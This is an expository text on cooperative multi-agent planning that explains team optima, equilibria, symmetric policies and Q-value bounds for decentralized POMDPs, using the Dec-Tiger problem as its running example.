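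Here is a small case in which the theorem applies. Two agents want their actions to add up to an unknown quantity $x$, but large actions are expensive, so the payoff is $-(x - a_1 - a_2)^2 - a_1^2 - a_2^2$. The quantity is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and agent $i$ reads $y_i$, which is $x$ plus independent normal noise of variance 1. Stationarity requires

$$a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid y_1] - \mathbb{E}[a_2 \mid y_1]\big),$$

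and the same for agent 2. Both $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y_1]$ and $\mathbb{E}[y_2 \mid y_1]$ equal $y_1/2$. Trying $a_i = k y_i$ gives $k = (1/2 - k/2)/2$, so $k = 1/5$. Each agent should act on one fifth of its reading, and since the payoff is strictly concave, no other joint policy does as well. Yüksel and Saldi note that linear policies of this kind are optimal for static teams with quadratic costs and normally distributed signals in general.

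If the payoff is concave but not smooth, a joint choice that no player can improve alone may still not be the best one. Suppose two people lift a table, each chooses a height between 0 and 1, and the payoff is the lower of the two heights. This function is concave, but it has a kink wherever the heights are equal. If both choose 0, neither can raise the payoff alone, but the payoff would be higher if both chose 1.

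Finite games such as the tiger game lack the guarantee for a more basic reason. An agent can't change its action by a small amount, since there is no action between opening a door and listening, so there is no derivative to set to zero. If the agents randomize and the probabilities are treated as the actions, the expected payoff is smooth, but in general it is not concave. Suppose each agent ignores the sounds and opens the left door with probability $p$, and the right door otherwise. The team's expected payoff is −15 at $p = 0$ and at $p = 1$, but −57.5 at $p = 1/2$, where the agents choose different doors half the time. A concave function can't be lower at the midpoint than at both ends.

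### Why random choices and shared signals do not help

Randomizing does not raise the best value a team can achieve if its members can agree on a plan beforehand. Suppose the agents toss coins, alone or together, to decide which policies to use, and that the joint policy $\beta$ comes up with probability $\mu(\beta)$. The expected payoff is

$$\sum_{\beta} \mu(\beta)\, V(\beta) \le \max_{\beta} V(\beta),$$

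because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The team might as well use the best of these joint policies every time.

The same argument supports the earlier statement that every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has an optimal deterministic joint policy. An agent might also make a new random choice at every stage. To cover this case, Oliehoek and colleagues use Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem that any such policy has an equivalent one in which the agent makes all its random choices before the task begins.

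In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint policy at random and tells each player only its own part, and no player can gain by disobeying. This can help players whose interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. They can flip a coin that both can see to decide who swerves, which avoids a crash and treats them equally. In a team, both drivers receive the same payoff, so it does not matter who swerves and they can agree on it in advance without a coin. The value of a correlated equilibrium in a cooperative game is an average over the values of joint policies, so it cannot exceed the value of the team optimum.

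All this assumes that the signal carries no information about the state or the types. Yüksel and Saldi state that common randomness from outside doesn't improve a static team's performance if it is independent of the rest of the problem. In the tiger game, a mediator that knew what both agents had heard could tell them when to open the same door and raise the expected payoff from 9.19 to 17.02, but it would be acting as a communication channel.

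### Ties and identical agents

A game can have several team optima. Oliehoek and colleagues give the example of two agents that want to meet at location A or B and do not care which. It is optimal for both to go to A or for both to go to B, but if each agent takes its part from a different optimum, they miss each other. A central planner avoids this problem by picking one joint policy and giving each agent its part. If each agent computes the plan for itself, the agents need a rule that makes them all pick the same one, and Oliehoek and colleagues suggest agreeing on an ordering beforehand.

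The ordering has to rank joint policies rather than each agent's actions separately, as an example from Emmons and colleagues shows. Two self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis make different trips and 1 if they make the same trip, so there are two optima, one for each way of dividing the trips. If each taxi takes the alphabetically first trip that appears in some optimum, both drive home. An ordering of joint policies would select one optimum, such as the first taxi going home and the second going to work, provided the taxis know which of them is first.

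If the taxis run identical software and have nothing to tell them apart, they must use the same policy. Both deterministic policies have a payoff of 1, and randomizing now helps. If each taxi drives to work with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $1 + 2p(1-p)$, which is highest, at 1.5, when $p = 1/2$. This doesn't contradict the averaging argument, because the average includes joint policies in which the taxis behave differently, and two identical taxis cannot choose one of those directly.

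Tossing fair coins is also an equilibrium, because if one taxi tosses a coin, the other gets 1.5 whatever it does. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that in a game with a common payoff, any joint policy that is locally optimal among the symmetric ones is a Nash equilibrium. A joint policy is symmetric if interchangeable agents use the same policy, and locally optimal if no small change that preserves the symmetry raises the payoff.

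To see why, suppose one agent could gain by switching to some action. If all the interchangeable agents move a small probability $\varepsilon$ to that action, the chance that exactly one of them changes what it does is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that two or more do is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the gain from single changes outweighs any loss from simultaneous ones, so the joint policy was not locally optimal.

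Here too, an equilibrium need not be optimal. If both groups of passengers are so large that each needs two taxis, the payoff is 1 when the taxis make the same trip and 0 otherwise. It is still an equilibrium for each taxi to choose its trip by tossing a fair coin, but the value of this policy, 0.5, is the lowest of any symmetric policy.

The theorem implies that once agents learning a single shared policy reach a symmetric local optimum, retraining one agent while the others stay fixed cannot raise the payoff. At least two agents have to change. In the taxi game, a small joint change is enough. If one taxi becomes slightly more likely to drive home, the other does strictly better by driving to work, and the payoff can rise from 1.5 towards 2. Emmons and colleagues show that, outside certain degenerate games, small joint changes of this kind can improve any symmetric local optimum that is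 not deterministic.

To see how often the best symmetric policy is mixed, researchers generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. They searched each game with 20 runs of two learning algorithms. When payoffs were random, the best solution found was mixed in 36% to 60% of games, depending on game size. In games designed to reward everyone for choosing the same action, the best solution found was never mixed.

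Agents with identical policies do not always need to randomize, because they can still act differently when their histories differ. The team optimum of the two-listen tiger game is symmetric and deterministic. A planner that searched only symmetric deterministic policies would still find this optimum, and would have 81 policies to compare instead of 6,561. However, it would miss the better solution in a game like that of the taxis.

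### Histories that the plan never reaches

An equilibrium does not restrict an agent's action at a history of probability 0, since that action has no effect on the expected payoff. Game theorists usually deal with this through subgame perfection, which requires the players' policies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. A subgame is a part of the game that begins at a point where all players know exactly what has happened so far.

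Oliehoek and colleagues explain why requiring subgame perfection does not rule out any Nash equilibria in a Dec-POMDP. An agent never learns which observations the others received, so the only subgame is the whole task, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. For example, in the three-stage Dec-Tiger problem, the plan in which both agents always open the left door is a Nash equilibrium and therefore subgame perfect, even though it is worth −45 and the optimal plan is worth 5.19.

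Sequential equilibrium gives the agents beliefs at such histories. It pairs the joint policy with a belief for each agent at each of its possible histories. Each belief is a probability distribution over the histories of all agents together, and the policy must prescribe the best action given that belief. The beliefs must follow from the joint policy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. At histories that the policy never reaches, they must be the limit of the beliefs one would get if every agent made every possible mistake with a tiny probability that shrinks to zero.

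Suppose the agents follow the optimal three-stage plan for the tiger problem. The first agent hears the tiger on the left, opens the right door by mistake instead of listening a second time, and then hears another sound from the left. Under a policy that maps only observations to actions, this history is LL (two sounds from the left), so the agent opens the right door. But the mistake reset the tiger's position, so the second sound gives no information about where the tiger is, and it is equally likely to be behind either door.

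The partner does not know about the mistake and will act on its own two sounds as planned. Given what it heard, the first agent can calculate that the partner will open the right door with probability 0.3725, the left door with probability 0.1275, and listen with probability 0.5. Opening the right door has an expected reward of −41.34 and listening has an expected reward of −24, so sequential equilibrium requires the agent to listen. The original plan is still a team optimum because its value does not depend on what it prescribes after this mistake.

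Oliehoek and colleagues cite the game theorist Ken Binmore's remark that rational players stay on the equilibrium path because of what they expect would happen if they left it. A planner also has to know what would follow each alternative, so Oliehoek and colleagues use sequential rationality to compute Q-values.

Sequential equilibrium does not rule out poor coordination. Suppose again that both agents always open the left door, but one of them listens by mistake at the first stage. Its partner's action resets the tiger, so the agent learns nothing from the sound about where the tiger is now. At the next stage, opening the left door is still its best action, with an expected reward of −15 compared with −46 for listening. The same holds after any other mistake, so the plan worth −45 is also a sequential equilibrium.

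## Choosing the payoffs

In every game but the last, the payoffs have to account for later rewards. Suppose a planner solves one game per stage, starting at stage 0. After each game, it adds the resulting decision rule to the past policy and builds the next stage's game from that policy, until every stage has a decision rule. This forward pass solves only $h$ games out of the whole tree, but no later game can undo a bad early choice, so the quality of the final policy depends on the payoffs.

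Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues used this method with approximate payoffs to plan for robot teams. In their paper on Q-value functions, Oliehoek and colleagues show which payoffs make the method exact, why those payoffs are so hard to compute, and what a planner can use instead.

### Payoffs that make one forward pass optimal

Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal deterministic joint policy, which maps observation histories to actions. Its Q-value is the expected reward from stage $t$ on if the agents have joint history $\vec\theta^{\,t}$, take joint action $a$ now, and follow $\pi^*$ from the next stage:

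$$Q^{\pi^*}(\vec\theta^{\,t}, a) = R(\vec\theta^{\,t}, a) + \sum_{o} P(o \mid \vec\theta^{\,t}, a)\, Q^{\pi^*}\big(\vec\theta^{\,t+1}, \pi^*(\vec\theta^{\,t+1})\big).$$

Here $\vec\theta^{\,t+1} = (\vec\theta^{\,t}, a, o)$, and the second term is absent at the last stage.

The formula comes from splitting the value of $\pi^*$ by stage. Let $V^t(\pi^*)$ be the reward that $\pi^*$ is expected to earn from stage $t$ on. At the last stage, this is the average of $R(\vec\theta^{\,h-1}, \pi^*(\vec\theta^{\,h-1}))$ over the joint histories that can occur. One stage earlier, it is the expected reward of that stage plus $V^{h-1}(\pi^*)$. Every joint history at stage $h-1$ extends exactly one joint history at stage $h-2$, and its probability is the probability of the shorter history times the probability of the new observations. Grouping the terms by the shorter history, and repeating this for each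 earlier stage, gives

$$V^t(\pi^*) = \sum_{\vec\theta^{\,t}} P(\vec\theta^{\,t} \mid b^0, \varphi^{t,*})\, Q^{\pi^*}\big(\vec\theta^{\,t}, \pi^*(\vec\theta^{\,t})\big),$$

where $\varphi^{t,*}$ is the part of $\pi^*$ before stage $t$. The right-hand side is the expected payoff of a joint policy in the game for stage $t$, with $Q^{\pi^*}$ as the payoff function.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that a forward pass with these payoffs yields an optimal joint policy. One can see this by replacing the decision rules of $\pi^*$ one at a time with those the pass finds. The plan starts as $\pi^*$, which is optimal. When the pass reaches stage $t$, the plan has the new rules for earlier stages and the rules of $\pi^*$ from stage $t$ on, and we may assume by induction that it is still optimal. The expected payoff of a joint policy $\beta$ in the game for stage $t$ is the team's expected reward from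 that stage on if it uses $\beta$ at stage $t$ and the rules of $\pi^*$ afterwards. No $\beta$ can have a higher expected payoff than the stage-$t$ rule of $\pi^*$, because putting it into the plan would then give a plan better than the optimum. Any team optimum of the game therefore has the same expected payoff as that rule, and putting it into the plan leaves the total value unchanged. After the last stage, the pass has replaced every rule and the plan is still optimal.

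The argument also holds when a game has several team optima. The planner may pick any of them, even one that differs from $\pi^*$.

### Why a backward computation fails

The formula for $Q^{\pi^*}$ contains $\pi^*$, which is what the planner is trying to find. In a single-agent problem this causes no trouble, because the planner can work out the optimal policy and its Q-values together, from the last stage to the first. For a POMDP with belief $b$, each step back is

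$$Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + \sum_{o} P(o \mid b, a)\, \max_{a'} Q(b^{ao}, a'),$$

where $b^{ao}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. The planner first finds the best action for each belief the agent might have at the next stage, and then averages the results. The best action depends only on the belief and the stage, so it does not matter how the agent came to hold that belief.

In a team, the planner has to find the best decision rule for the next stage rather than the best joint action for each joint history. The best rule depends on how likely the joint histories are, and therefore on the past policy. To compute the Q-values for stage $t$, the planner needs the decision rule for stage $t+1$, which depends on the policy up to and including stage $t$. But the Q-values for stage $t$ were supposed to help choose that policy.

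The three-stage tiger problem shows the effect. At stage 0 both agents listen, and the first hears the tiger on the right while the second hears it on the left. At stage 1 both listen again. The question is how much reward the team should expect from stage 1 on.

Suppose first that the plan was for both agents to listen at stage 1 whatever they had heard. The best rule for stage 2 is then the familiar one of opening a door only after two matching sounds. There is a 12.75% chance that each agent hears a second sound from the same side as its first, so that they open different doors and lose 100. Over all cases, the expected reward from stage 1 on is −10.78.

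Now suppose the plan has the first agent open the right door at stage 1 if it has heard the tiger on the left. It has heard the tiger on the right, so it still listens. But the second agent does not know what its partner heard. If the second agent hears the tiger on the left twice, it must allow for a 74.5% chance that its partner has opened a door and reset the tiger, so the best rule for stage 2 has it listen instead of opening the right door. The expected reward from stage 1 on is now −6.75. The joint history and joint action are the same in both cases, and the values differ only because of what the first agent would have done if it had heard the tiger on the left.

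Oliehoek and colleagues conjecture that every kind of decentralized decision making with imperfect information has this problem. The only clear solution they see is to compute values for all possible past policies.

### Values that depend on the past policy

The past policy can be made part of the Q-value. Let $\varphi^{t+1}$ contain the decision rules for stages 0 to $t$, and write $\varphi^{t+1}(\vec\theta^{\,t})$ for the joint action it prescribes at $\vec\theta^{\,t}$. The optimal value is then

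$$Q^*(\vec\theta^{\,t}, \varphi^{t+1}) = R\big(\vec\theta^{\,t}, \varphi^{t+1}(\vec\theta^{\,t})\big) + \sum_{o} P\big(o \mid \vec\theta^{\,t}, \varphi^{t+1}(\vec\theta^{\,t})\big)\, Q^*\big(\vec\theta^{\,t+1}, (\varphi^{t+1}, \delta^{t+1,*}_{\varphi})\big),$$

again without the second term at the last stage. The next decision rule is the team optimum of the game that follows this particular past policy:

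$$\delta^{t+1,*}_{\varphi} = \arg\max_{\beta} \sum_{\vec\theta^{\,t+1}} P(\vec\theta^{\,t+1} \mid b^0, \varphi^{t+1})\, Q^*\big(\vec\theta^{\,t+1}, (\varphi^{t+1}, \beta)\big).$$

Oliehoek and colleagues call this version sequentially rational because it assumes the best possible continuation after any past policy, including a bad one. The values of $Q^{\pi^*}$ lack this property. For example, if both agents open the left door at the first stage of the three-stage tiger problem, $Q^{\pi^*}$ gives a value of −24.29, because the agents then follow $\pi^*$ as if they had listened and treat the meaningless first sound as evidence. The best continuation is to listen twice, which gives a value of −19. The difference doesn't matter for a forward pass, because both values are far below the 5.19 that the team can expect if it listens at the first stage.

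The two equations define a dynamic program that runs from the last stage to the first:

1. For every past policy that covers all stages but the last, build the last game with immediate rewards as payoffs and solve it.
2. Use the solutions to compute the value of each joint history one stage earlier.
3. For every past policy that is one stage shorter, choose the decision rule that gives the highest expected value, and continue in this way to stage 0.
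4. At stage 0 the past policy is a single joint action. Choose the best one and read off the stored decision rules, stage by stage.

Unfortunately, this takes as much work as listing every plan. Step 1 alone covers every last-stage game in the tree, and solving them all by brute force means comparing as many joint policies as there are complete plans. A faster way to solve a single game would help, but the number of games would still be doubly exponential in the horizon. (A later reformulation replaces the past policy with the distribution over states and joint histories that it produces.)

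### Payoffs that assume better information

The planner can avoid this circularity by assuming that the agents will soon know more than they really will. The payoff functions QMDP, QPOMDP and QBG are based on different assumptions about what the agents know from the next stage on.

QMDP assumes that the agents will see the state. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed it in 1995 for a single agent with noisy sensors, and Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues used it for their robot teams. The planner first solves the task as a Markov decision process in which one controller observes the state and chooses joint actions:

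$$Q^t_{\mathrm{M}}(s, a) = R(s, a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \max_{a'} Q^{t+1}_{\mathrm{M}}(s', a').$$

The state at the current stage is still uncertain, so the payoff is the average of these values under the joint belief:

$$Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}(\vec\theta^{\,t}, a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \vec\theta^{\,t}, b^0)\, Q^t_{\mathrm{M}}(s, a).$$

QPOMDP assumes that the agents share all their observations at once. The state stays hidden, but everyone has the same joint belief $b$, so the team can act like a single agent with many sensors:

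$$Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}(b, a) = R(b, a) + \sum_{o} P(o \mid b, a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}(b^{ao}, a').$$

QBG assumes that the agents share their observations one stage late. At each stage, they all know the joint history up to the previous stage and the joint action they took then, but each has only its own latest observation. The payoff is

$$Q_{\mathrm{BG}}(\vec\theta^{\,t}, a) = R(\vec\theta^{\,t}, a) + \max_{\beta} \sum_{o} P(o \mid \vec\theta^{\,t}, a)\, Q_{\mathrm{BG}}\big(\vec\theta^{\,t+1}, \beta(o)\big),$$

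where $\beta(o) = \langle \beta_1(o_1), \dots, \beta_n(o_n) \rangle$ and $\beta_i$ maps agent $i$'s latest observation to an action. Compared with QPOMDP, the maximization has moved outside the sum. The planner must fix a rule for each agent before it knows which joint observation occurs, instead of choosing a joint action for each joint observation separately.

The maximization over $\beta$ is itself a cooperative Bayesian game, and the planner must solve one for every joint history and joint action. These games are small because an agent's type is a single observation instead of its whole history. In the tiger problem, each one has two types per agent and 81 joint policies at every stage, whereas the ordinary game for stage 4 has 16 types per agent and 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joint policies.

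Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, in *Dec-POMDPs with delayed communication*, show that QBG is the exact optimal value for teams whose messages arrive one stage late. They consider robots on a poor wireless link, which may need to send a message several times before it gets through. Waiting for all the others' observations before each action would slow the team down, so each robot sends its own observation and acts immediately. By the next stage, it has received its partners' earlier observations, so it can reconstruct the previous joint history, look up the solution of the small game that follows, and carry out its own part.

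### The first listen in the tiger problem

The two-stage tiger problem shows how much the assumed information matters. Suppose both agents listen at stage 0, which gives a reward of −2. The reward they can expect at stage 1 depends on what they know by then.

In the real problem, each agent has heard one sound and does not know what its partner heard. The best they can do is listen again for another −2, so the first listen has a Q-value of −4. QBG gives the same value because, with a delay of one stage, the sounds from the first listen would reach the partner only after the task is over.

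Under QPOMDP, the agents compare their sounds before acting. The sounds came from the same side with probability 0.745, in which case the agents open the other door together for an expected reward of 17.89. Otherwise the sounds cancel out and both agents listen. The Q-value is −2 + 0.745 × 17.89 − 0.255 × 2 = 10.8.

Under QMDP, the agents see where the tiger is and open the treasure door together, so the Q-value is −2 + 20 = 18.

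Repeating these calculations for longer tasks gives the value of the first listen at each horizon:

| Horizon | Q* | QBG | QPOMDP | QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 10.8 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 13.0 | 38 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 22.7 | 58 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 10.7 | 26.8 | 78 |

From horizon 3 on, QBG is also too high. A team with delayed messages can listen twice, and both agents then know what both heard in the first round. If those two sounds match, the agents open the same door with no risk of choosing different ones. In the real team, each agent has to rely on its own two sounds. The values in the table do not always rise with the horizon, because an extra stage may add little more than another round of listening.

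### Why the order never changes

In every row of the table, Q* ≤ QBG ≤ QPOMDP ≤ QMDP. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that this ordering holds for every Dec-POMDP, every joint history and every joint action. It holds because a team that plans optimally can ignore extra information, so having more cannot hurt it.

The proof can use induction backwards from the last stage, where all four values equal the expected immediate reward. For the inductive step, suppose the order holds at stage $t+1$.

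QBG is an upper bound on Q* for any past policy. Given a past policy, the best decision rule for the next stage assigns each agent an action for each of its histories. Once the joint history $\vec\theta^{\,t}$ and the joint action are fixed, an agent's next history depends only on its next observation, so for this joint history the rule is one of the policies $\beta$ over which QBG maximizes. The maximization is separate for each joint history, while the team must use one rule for all of them, so Q* ≤ QBG.

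For QBG ≤ QPOMDP, compare the positions of the maximization. Picking the best joint action for each joint observation gives at least as much as any fixed rule:

$$\max_{\beta} \sum_{o} P(o)\, f(o, \beta(o)) \le \sum_{o} P(o)\, \max_{a'} f(o, a').$$

Moving the maximization inward once more, this time past the average over states, gives QPOMDP ≤ QMDP. A controller that observes the state can choose the best joint action for each state, whereas a controller with only a belief must choose one joint action for all the states that are possible under that belief.

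Oliehoek and colleagues use a longer argument, based on teams whose observations reach everyone $k$ stages late. With $k = 0$ the optimal value is QPOMDP, and with $k = 1$ it is QBG. With $k = h$ the problem is the original Dec-POMDP, because no observations arrive before the task ends. They prove that adding a stage of delay never raises the value. Delays of two or more stages therefore give further bounds between Q* and QBG, but they take more computation.

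All three substitutes are therefore admissible heuristics, meaning that they never underestimate future reward. A search over past policies can use them to rule out branches without losing the optimum, but a single forward pass is not guaranteed to find it.

### How bad payoffs show up in the plan

QMDP assumes that the state will be revealed at the next stage, so it gives the team no reason to gather information. The tiger problem is an extreme case, because once the agents can see the tiger, they earn 20 at every remaining stage, whatever they do now. Every QMDP payoff is therefore the immediate reward plus a constant, so a forward pass with QMDP maximizes the reward of one stage at a time.

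At horizon 3 this does no harm. Listening has the best immediate reward at the first two stages, and opening a door after two matching sounds is best at the last, so the forward pass finds the optimal plan, which is worth 5.19. QMDP values the first listen at 38, but the error is the same for every joint policy, so it cancels out when the planner compares them.

At horizon 4, a planner using QMDP opens a door too early. After two rounds of listening, the agents can either open a door if their sounds match, for an expected reward of 9.19, or listen a third time for −2. Opening resets the tiger, so the best they can do at the last stage is listen again for −2, which brings the total to 7.19. If they listen a third time and then open a door only after three matching sounds, they can expect 10.80 at the last stage, or 8.80 in total. QMDP values opening at 29.19 and listening at 18, so the planner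 opens. Oliehoek and colleagues report that the QMDP plan is worth 3.19, while a single pass with QPOMDP or QBG finds the optimal plan, worth 4.80.

QPOMDP gives agents the right incentive to learn about the state, but not to learn what the other agents know. It assumes that every agent already has all the observations, so it can undervalue actions that help the agents coordinate. For example, if one agent can mark a blackboard to tell the other what it has heard, the mark has no value under QPOMDP, although it might be the agent's most useful action. QBG has a similar weakness because it assumes that the partner will receive the same information one stage later.

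### How far the bounds are from the optimum

Oliehoek and colleagues examined how tight the bounds are beyond the first stage by computing the highest Q-value at each joint history for the four-stage tiger problem and for a three-stage problem in which two robots try to meet on a two-by-two grid. The bounds were close to Q* at some joint histories and far above it at others. In the tiger problem, joint histories with the same joint belief sometimes had different optimal values. QPOMDP and QBG can't reproduce such differences, because at a given stage they assign the same values to all joint histories with the same joint belief.

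The gap between QPOMDP and QBG can be large. In their paper on delayed communication, Oliehoek and colleagues used an approximate solver to estimate both values at the start of longer tasks. For the tiger problem, the values were 60.29 and 34.59 at horizon 10, and 93.59 and 53.16 at horizon 15. For a navigation task where two robots had to reach their goals without colliding, they were 0.140 and 0.0796 at horizon 10. Since both are optimal values for teams that communicate, the difference is also the value a team loses when messages arrive one stage late.

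Loose bounds also make it hard to judge approximate methods. An approximate method might find the best possible plan for the five-stage tiger problem, worth 7.03, but a QPOMDP bound of 26.8 would not rule out a far better one. In their paper on incremental clustering, Oliehoek and colleagues give this as one reason for wanting exact solutions.

Another way to measure tightness is to count how many partial plans a search must evaluate before it can prove that it has found the optimum. In the experiments from the paper on Q-value functions, the counts were:

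| Problem and horizon | QMDP | QPOMDP | QBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 3 | 105,228 | 6,651 | 6,651 |
| Tiger, 4 | 37.5 billion | 560 million | 301 million |
| Tiger on the left with probability 0.8, 4 | 33.9 billion | 775 million | 86 million |
| Meeting on a grid, 3 | 29.7 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Firefighting with three houses, 4 | 25.7 billion | 517 million | 517 million |

For the four-stage tiger problem, the search took five days with QMDP, 99 minutes with QPOMDP and 53 minutes with QBG. Computing the QBG values took less than a second. With three stages, however, the search took only 0.02 seconds and computing the QBG values took just as long, so QPOMDP was the better choice. In the firefighting problem, where two agents try to put out fires in a row of houses, the extra computation for QBG did not reduce the number of partial plans.

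The results were less regular with a single forward pass. When the tiger started on the left with probability 0.8, only QBG led to the optimal plan at horizon 3. At horizon 4, QMDP and QBG both did, but QPOMDP did not, even though it is a tighter bound than QMDP. A forward pass depends on which joint policy ranks highest in each game, and a tighter bound may still rank the policies in the wrong order.

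### Storing the bounds

For QMDP, the planner needs one number for each stage, state and joint action. It can compute the payoff for a joint history on demand, and only for histories that are possible under the past policy. QPOMDP and QBG need much more memory because the value of a joint history depends on the values of its successors. The planner therefore has to evaluate the whole tree of joint histories, which has $(|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{O}|)^t$ histories at stage $t$. In the tiger problem this is $36^t$, and each history has nine joint actions, so stage 4 alone requires about 15 million values. QBG also requires solving a small game at each step, which multiplies the work by up to $|\mathcal{A}_*|^{\,n|\mathcal{O}_*|}$, a factor that doesn't grow with the horizon.

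There is a second way to store these values, which comes from single-agent planning. If the team has settled on a joint action and on what to do after each observation, its expected reward is an average over states, weighted by the joint belief. The planner can store it as a vector $v$ with one entry per state, and the expected reward for joint belief $b$ is the inner product $b \cdot v$. The Q-value of a joint action is the highest of these products over all the vectors stored for it:

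$$Q^t(b, a) = \max_{v \in \mathcal{V}^t_a} b \cdot v.$$

This works for both QPOMDP and QBG. For QBG, the planner combines only vectors that fit a common rule $\beta$ for the agents' latest observations.

At the last stage, each joint action needs one vector, which lists its immediate rewards. The tiger problem therefore needs nine vectors with two entries each, or 18 numbers. Working backwards from there, the planner can discard any vector that is not the best for any belief, but in the worst case it can't discard any, and the number of vectors grows doubly exponentially with the number of stages to go.

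The tree is therefore small at the early stages, and there are few vectors at the late ones. In the paper on incremental clustering, Oliehoek and colleagues combine the two in a hybrid representation. The planner starts at the last stage with vectors. Before each step back, it compares the size of the current set of vectors with the number of values a tree would need at the earlier stage. While the vectors take less space, it computes a new set and prunes it. Once the tree is smaller, it stores one value per joint history and joint action for all remaining stages. Under mild assumptions, chiefly that the number of vectors does not fall again at earlier stages, this is the smallest possible combination of the two.

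The savings made QBG usable for much longer tasks. Oliehoek and colleagues tested it with a search method that also merges equivalent histories, allowing 2 GB of memory and an hour of search time. In a small version of the trash-collecting problem, they solved the task up to horizon 5 with QBG stored as a tree, 18 with QMDP, and 70 with the hybrid representation of QBG. In a problem where travel agents assign customers to hotels with limited space, the longest horizon they could solve rose from 4 to 9. In the firefighting problem, however, they reached longer horizons with QMDP than with QBG, because QMDP is quick to compute, though loose. In the problem where two robots push boxes, which has 100 states and 25 joint observations, they could not compute QBG beyond horizon 4 within the limits, even in hybrid form.

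## Solving a single game

With the types, prior and payoffs in place, the planner has to find the joint policy with the highest expected payoff. The obvious method is to evaluate every joint policy and keep the best. If $|\mathcal{A}_*|$ and $|\Theta_*|$ are the largest numbers of actions and types that any agent has, there are up to

$$|\mathcal{A}_*|^{\,n|\Theta_*|}$$

joint policies. In the tiger game after two rounds of listening, this is $3^8 = 6{,}561$. A computer can check these in an instant, but one more type per agent multiplies the number by nine.

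The planner can save much of this work by listing the policies of all agents but one. Once those policies are fixed, the last agent's best action for one type does not depend on its action for another, so the planner can work out that agent's policy one type at a time. In the two-listen tiger game, this leaves 81 policies to try. At stage 4, where each agent has 16 types, it leaves 43 million instead of 1.9 × 10¹⁵. But at stage 5, where each agent has 32 types, it still leaves 1.9 × 10¹⁵.

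### Why one game is already hard

Finding the team optimum is NP-hard, as a map-colouring game shows. Two agents each receive the name of a country, and the two countries are either the same or neighbours. Each agent names one of three colours. The payoff is 1 if they name the same colour for the same country or different colours for neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The agents can guarantee a payoff of 1 only if both follow the same valid colouring of the whole map, and deciding whether a map has a valid three-colouring is NP-complete.

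Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, proved that the problem is still NP-hard with two agents, two actions each, and costs of only 0 or 1. Their proof uses a detection task in which two sensors each take a measurement and send one bit to a centre, which multiplies the bits to choose between two hypotheses. Finding the sensor rules with the lowest probability of error is hard even when the two measurements together determine the correct hypothesis, so the difficulty comes from dividing the information between the sensors rather than from noise.

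Some special cases are easy. If the measurements are independent given the true hypothesis, each sensor has an optimal rule that compares a likelihood ratio with a threshold. A sensor with $N$ possible measurements then has only $N+1$ rules worth trying. Efficient algorithms can also decide whether two agents with two actions each can avoid failure altogether, because each forbidden pair of actions restricts just two yes-or-no choices. The problem becomes NP-complete if one of the agents has a third action.

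According to Tsitsiklis and Athans, the problem is difficult because, although finding an equilibrium may be fairly easy, there is no simple test of whether it is also the team optimum. These results express the computation required in terms of the size of the game's payoff table, which itself grows exponentially with the stage.

### Improving one agent at a time

Alternating maximization looks for an equilibrium directly. The planner starts with any joint policy, often a random one, and fixes the policies of all agents but one. For each type of the remaining agent, it chooses the action

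$$\beta_i(\theta_i) = \arg\max_{a_i} \sum_{\theta_{-i}} P(\theta)\, u\big(\theta, (a_i, \beta_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))\big).$$

The planner then does the same for each agent in turn until no agent's policy can be improved. Each step takes at most one pass through the payoff table. The value never falls. If the planner changes a policy only when this raises the value, the method eventually stops, because there are finitely many joint policies. It stops at an equilibrium, which may be arbitrarily far from the team optimum.

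In the tiger game, suppose the initial policy for both agents is to always listen, which has a value of −2. The first agent's best response is to open the other door after hearing the tiger behind the same door twice, which raises the value to 3.72. The second agent's best response is then to do the same, which raises the value to the optimum of 9.19. If the initial policy for both agents is instead to always open the left door, neither agent can improve the joint policy alone, so the method stops immediately with a value of −15.

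One can work out what happens from every starting point. The first agent moves first, so only the second agent's starting policy matters, and there are 81 of these. The result depends only on what that policy does after two matching sounds:

| Does the second agent open the door where it heard the tiger twice? | Starting policies | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 36 | 9.19 |
| After LL or after RR, but not both | 36 | −15 |
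| After both LL and RR | 9 | −58.41 |

The calculation breaks ties between equally good actions by picking the left door. In one of the equilibria worth −58.41, each agent opens the right door after RR and the left door otherwise. An agent that heard RR is fairly sure that the tiger is on the right, but it opens the right door because it expects its partner to do the same, and the penalty is smaller if both agents open the tiger's door than if they open different doors.

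The usual remedy is to run the method from many random starting points and keep the best result. Here a random start reaches the optimum with probability 36/81, or 4/9, so ten independent starts all miss it only about 0.3% of the time. In a larger game the planner does not know this probability, and even if many runs agree, their result may not be optimal. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* mentions that a specially constructed starting point can give some guarantee, but the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of agents.

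Planners also use alternating best responses on whole policies instead of a single stage, as Nair and colleagues did in 2003. More recently, *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) introduced Iterative Deterministic POMDP Planning for tasks where actions and observations have no random element and only the initial state is uncertain. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces a deterministic single-agent problem, which a specialized solver can handle quickly. To get starting policies, the planner lets each agent plan as if the others could see the state.

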